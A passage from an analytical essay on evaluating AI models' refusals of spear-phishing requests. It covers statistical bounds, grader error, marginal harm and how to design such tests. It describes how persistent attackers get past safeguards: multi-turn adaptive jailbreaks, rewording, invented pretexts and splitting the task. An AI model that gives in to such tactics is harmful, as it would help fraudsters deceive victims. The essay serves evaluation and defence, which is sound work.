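If each attempt has a 5.33% chance of success (*p*) and 1% of failed attempts lead to a ban (*s*), the fraudster has an 85% chance of succeeding before being banned. If 20% of failed attempts lead to a ban, that chance falls to 22%, unless the fraudster opens another account. No provider has published *s* for phishing.

### Counting only a perfect defence as success

One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests directly measures the effect of persistence. Automated attackers hold conversations of several turns and change tactics in response to the model's answers. When they get *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite unlike those used in its training.

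This measure, which counts a model as failing if any attempt succeeds, is much stricter than a refusal rate. If attempts were independent, a model that resisted 99% of them would have only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. For a 90% chance, it could fail on no more than about one attempt in 950. The measure also suits spear phishing, because a fraudster needs only one good email.

OpenAI runs the test without the production safeguards, such as filters and bans, that might stop an attacker early. Every attacker in the test also gets the full budget, although many real users would give up sooner. The test is therefore a better guide to how well Astra's training holds up against a determined attacker than to how often ordinary ChatGPT users get harmful help.

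### Small samples and zero failures

Even a test with no failures leaves room for a substantial failure rate if it is small. After *n* independent requests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as

*1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

This is a one-sided 95% bound, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials would be below 5%. It is about 3 divided by *n*.

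| Requests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Heiding and Lermen used ten requests per category, so a model that complied with none of them could still have a true compliance rate of 26%. Even a difference between seven and three compliant replies would not be statistically significant. Ten requests are enough to detect a model that fails most of the time, but too few to show that a model is safe in that category.

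The usual textbook margin of error is misleading for samples this small. For zero failures in ten trials, it gives a margin of zero, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on simulated tests of 3 to 100 items. In the smallest tests, only Bayesian and Wilson intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Heiding and Lermen used Wilson intervals for their click rates.

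A large test can have the same problem when it is used to judge a single subject. Anthropic's API result for Fable 5.1 is based on roughly 3,600 replies. If they were spread evenly over the 16 policy areas and phishing made up a quarter of one area, about 56 would concern phishing. Even with no failures among those 56, the upper bound on the failure rate for phishing would be about 5%. If the 56 were eight requests translated into seven languages, and the model tended to treat each request alike in every language, the bound could be as high as 31%.

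Even this calculation can't be done with some published figures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that if a developer reports 0% without giving the number of trials or how it rounded, the figure may not mean exactly zero failures.

Still, phishing is easier to test than many subjects. Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research lab, calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 requests without a failure rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. Kaur also calculates that zero failures in 520 requests is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. Kaur argues that no test of feasible size can certify a model against extremely rare failures. Models have often failed on phishing requests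 at rates of several percent or more, so a few hundred requests would reveal a lot if they resembled those that fraudsters send.

### What graders count

The rate also depends on which replies count as failures. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 requests, of which 80 mention fraud and 20 give no purpose. For the 80 that mention fraud, the model writes 10 phishing emails without comment and 8 with a note that they are for education only. It declines another 12 but explains what makes such emails believable, and the other 50 replies are harmless. For the 20 requests that give no purpose, it writes 16 emails.

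| What counts as a failure | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emails without a disclaimer, open requests only | 10 of 80 | 12.5% |
| All emails, open requests only | 18 of 80 | 22.5% |
| All emails and partial help, open requests only | 30 of 80 | 37.5% |
| The same, with requests that state no purpose included | 46 of 100 | 46% |

All four rates describe the same replies. An email with a disclaimer should clearly count as a failure, because a fraudster can delete the disclaimer. Partial help is harder to judge, since staff training may also explain why phishing works. A separate rate for requests with no stated purpose would let readers decide how much those requests matter.

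Test designers can also include requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of supposedly forbidden requests included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the set's ten requests about political activities clearly called for a reply that broke OpenAI's policy.

The definition of failure can also change how models compare. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 replies from each model. A model from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, while a Gemma model produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. Counting gibberish as a failure narrows the gap between them, but it shouldn't count in a test of phishing because nobody can use it to deceive a target.

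### How often graders are wrong

Most testers have another model grade the replies, and that model makes mistakes. If it correctly flags a share *t* of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, the measured failure rate is

*measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)*

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time. A grader that correctly grades about 80% of each system's replies can report a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 2%, a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other replies reports 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

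Studies disagree widely about how well graders match people. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that its grader, Llama Guard 3, agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies. All five errors were harmless replies that the grader called compliant. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders, including Llama Guard 3, with more than 6,000 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, the attack that looked most successful became the least successful once the paper corrected for false alarms.

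The difference probably comes mostly from the choice of replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* included only replies that another automated grader had flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the plain refusals that any grader would get right. Its result is a good reason to be wary of graders on disputed cases, but it doesn't mean that they are wrong about half of all replies. The replies also came from four open-weight models, and people graded them for willingness to comply, even where the content would not have worked.

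Disputed cases can still change the overall failure rate substantially. When *MultiBreak* (2026) applied two recent graders to the same two small models, the success rates differed by about 30% between graders. Using several graders only partly solves this, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The safest check is for people to grade a sample of each tested model's replies, so that readers can correct that model's rate for grading errors.

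A phishing email that claims to be from a bank and asks for a password is easy to grade. A friendly note about a conference is much harder, since two careful people might disagree about whether it is phishing. Graders are therefore likely to be least reliable on the requests that matter most for spear phishing.

### Harm beyond what the offender could already do

Even an accurate failure rate doesn't measure how much damage the failures cause. That depends partly on what the offender would have done if the model had refused. Anthropic uses this idea in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking help. In one example, a jailbreak gets a model to find a famous software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it adds nothing now that every scanner detects it. The scale isn't meant for fraud, but the same reasoning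 applies.

For phishing, the added loss can be written as

*added loss = (N₁d₁c₁ − N₀d₀c₀) × q × L*

Here *N* is the number of emails sent, *d* is the share delivered and *c* is the click rate. The subscript 1 marks the case where the model helps, and 0 marks the offender's next best option. As before, *q* is the chance that a click leads to a loss, and *L* is the average loss. For simplicity, *q* and *L* are the same in both cases.

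Suppose a hosted model helps a fraudster send 1,000 phishing emails, of which 80% arrive and 10% of those get a click, making 80 clicks. A weaker downloaded model with a 6% click rate would have produced 48, so the hosted model added 32. If 2% of clicks lead to a loss, averaging $1,000 each, its failure to refuse added $640 in expected losses. A fraudster with no other model might write 100 better emails by hand, with a click rate of 24%, and get about 19 clicks. The failure would then have added about $1,200, entirely because the model let the fraudster send more emails, as each handwritten one was more likely to get a click. If a downloaded model wrote equally good emails, the failure would have added nothing.

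Failures at the research stage may add more harm than failures at the writing stage, because a good research agent is harder to replace than a passable email. But the calculation depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured well, especially the click rate the same offender would get with an open-weight model.

Defences on the victim's side reduce the harm from every source, including downloaded models and human writers. A spam filter lowers *d*, while a second sign-in step or a bank's check on a new payee lowers *q*. Heiding and Lermen recommend cryptographic proof of who sent a message, and identity checks for people who buy domain names. Proof of the sender would help the finance manager if a fraudster posed as her existing supplier, but it would help less if the fraudster posed as a new one, because the message would come from the address it showed.

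### Deterrence and false assurance

Supporters of an imperfect guardrail can argue that it still deters many offenders. The earlier formula for bans also applies to users who give up. With a failure rate of 5.33%, a user who has a 50% chance of giving up after each refusal eventually succeeds 10% of the time, while one who has a 1% chance succeeds 85% of the time. The guardrail could therefore stop most opportunists but hardly any professionals.

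There is some evidence that guardrails can make models harder to misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work with the leading developers, Davies reports that testers broke the safeguards of every frontier model they tried, but that dedicated engineering had made this significantly harder. That work concerned general methods for getting harmful help over many exchanges. Developers put much less of this effort into fraud, and a simple excuse is often enough to get a model to write a phishing email.

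Refused attempts on a hosted service also leave evidence. A fraudster who rewords a request six times gives the provider six chances to notice, though the provider can't see requests made to a downloaded model. The evidence helps only if the provider looks for fraud and acts before the emails go out.

Critics can reply that an unreliable safeguard gives false assurance. An employer who reads that a model handles 99.5% of harmful requests safely might conclude that AI-written phishing is rare and put off improving payment checks. The figure wouldn't justify that conclusion, because it averages over many subjects, covers mostly openly harmful requests and applies to one company's product. Lawmakers could also mistake a high refusal rate for proof that a company had done enough. Heiding and Lermen want governments to consider making misuse monitoring compulsory, with possible liability for losses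 caused by inadequate safeguards. Basing that liability on refusal rates would reward companies for choosing easy tests.

Neither side has much direct evidence. Nobody has measured how many fraudsters a refusal deters, or whether employers relax their defences after reading a system card. False assurance is a reason to publish better figures and keep other defences in place, but not to remove a guardrail that stops even a minority of offenders with little inconvenience to honest users.

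### What a useful test would report

A test of spear phishing should cover both research and writing, separately and together in one conversation. The research part needs volunteers who agree to have a model look them up, because a web search would find nothing about invented people.

Evaluators should test each request in three versions: one that admits the fraud, one that gives a pretext and one that gives no purpose. Each set should also include matching legitimate requests, such as a trainer's sample phishing email or a salesperson's note to a stranger. Evaluators should report the results for each version separately, along with the number of requests. NIST, the US standards agency, gives similar advice based on tests in which attackers hijack agents. It says that results for individual tasks can be informative alongside the overall rate.

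If a version failed on none of about 300 different requests, testers could rule out a 1% failure rate. To reliably distinguish a model that fails 2% of the time from one that fails 4% of the time, they would need about 1,100 requests for each model. They should also run each request in a sample 20 to 50 times, because *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run matched the verdict from several runs only 92.5% of the time.

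Testing a model with single requests, however many, does not show how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 leading commercial models and found that success rates for single-turn attacks were a poor guide to those for longer attacks. Success rates ranged from 2% to 65% for single requests and from 8% to 88% when the attacker could adapt over several turns. A phishing test should therefore include attackers who reword requests, invent excuses and split up the task, and should report the share who succeed within 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

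Testers should try the model alone and then the full product, with its system prompt, filters and account monitoring. The difference would show how much protection the other layers add. Outside testers need the provider's permission, because otherwise a ban may end the test early. The provider shouldn't exempt the test accounts from monitoring, though, because the number of attempts before a ban is one of the most useful results.

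Testers should repeat the same private test after every significant update. OpenAI found that one version of GPT-5.2 scored lower than its predecessor on a jailbreak test. Some of the errors came from the grader, but others appeared to reflect a real decline on requests for illicit help. Broadwater suggests running repeated-sampling tests automatically whenever a developer deploys or updates a model. Developers should also run them when they introduce a new system prompt or filter, since either can change how a product responds to phishing requests even if the model stays the same.
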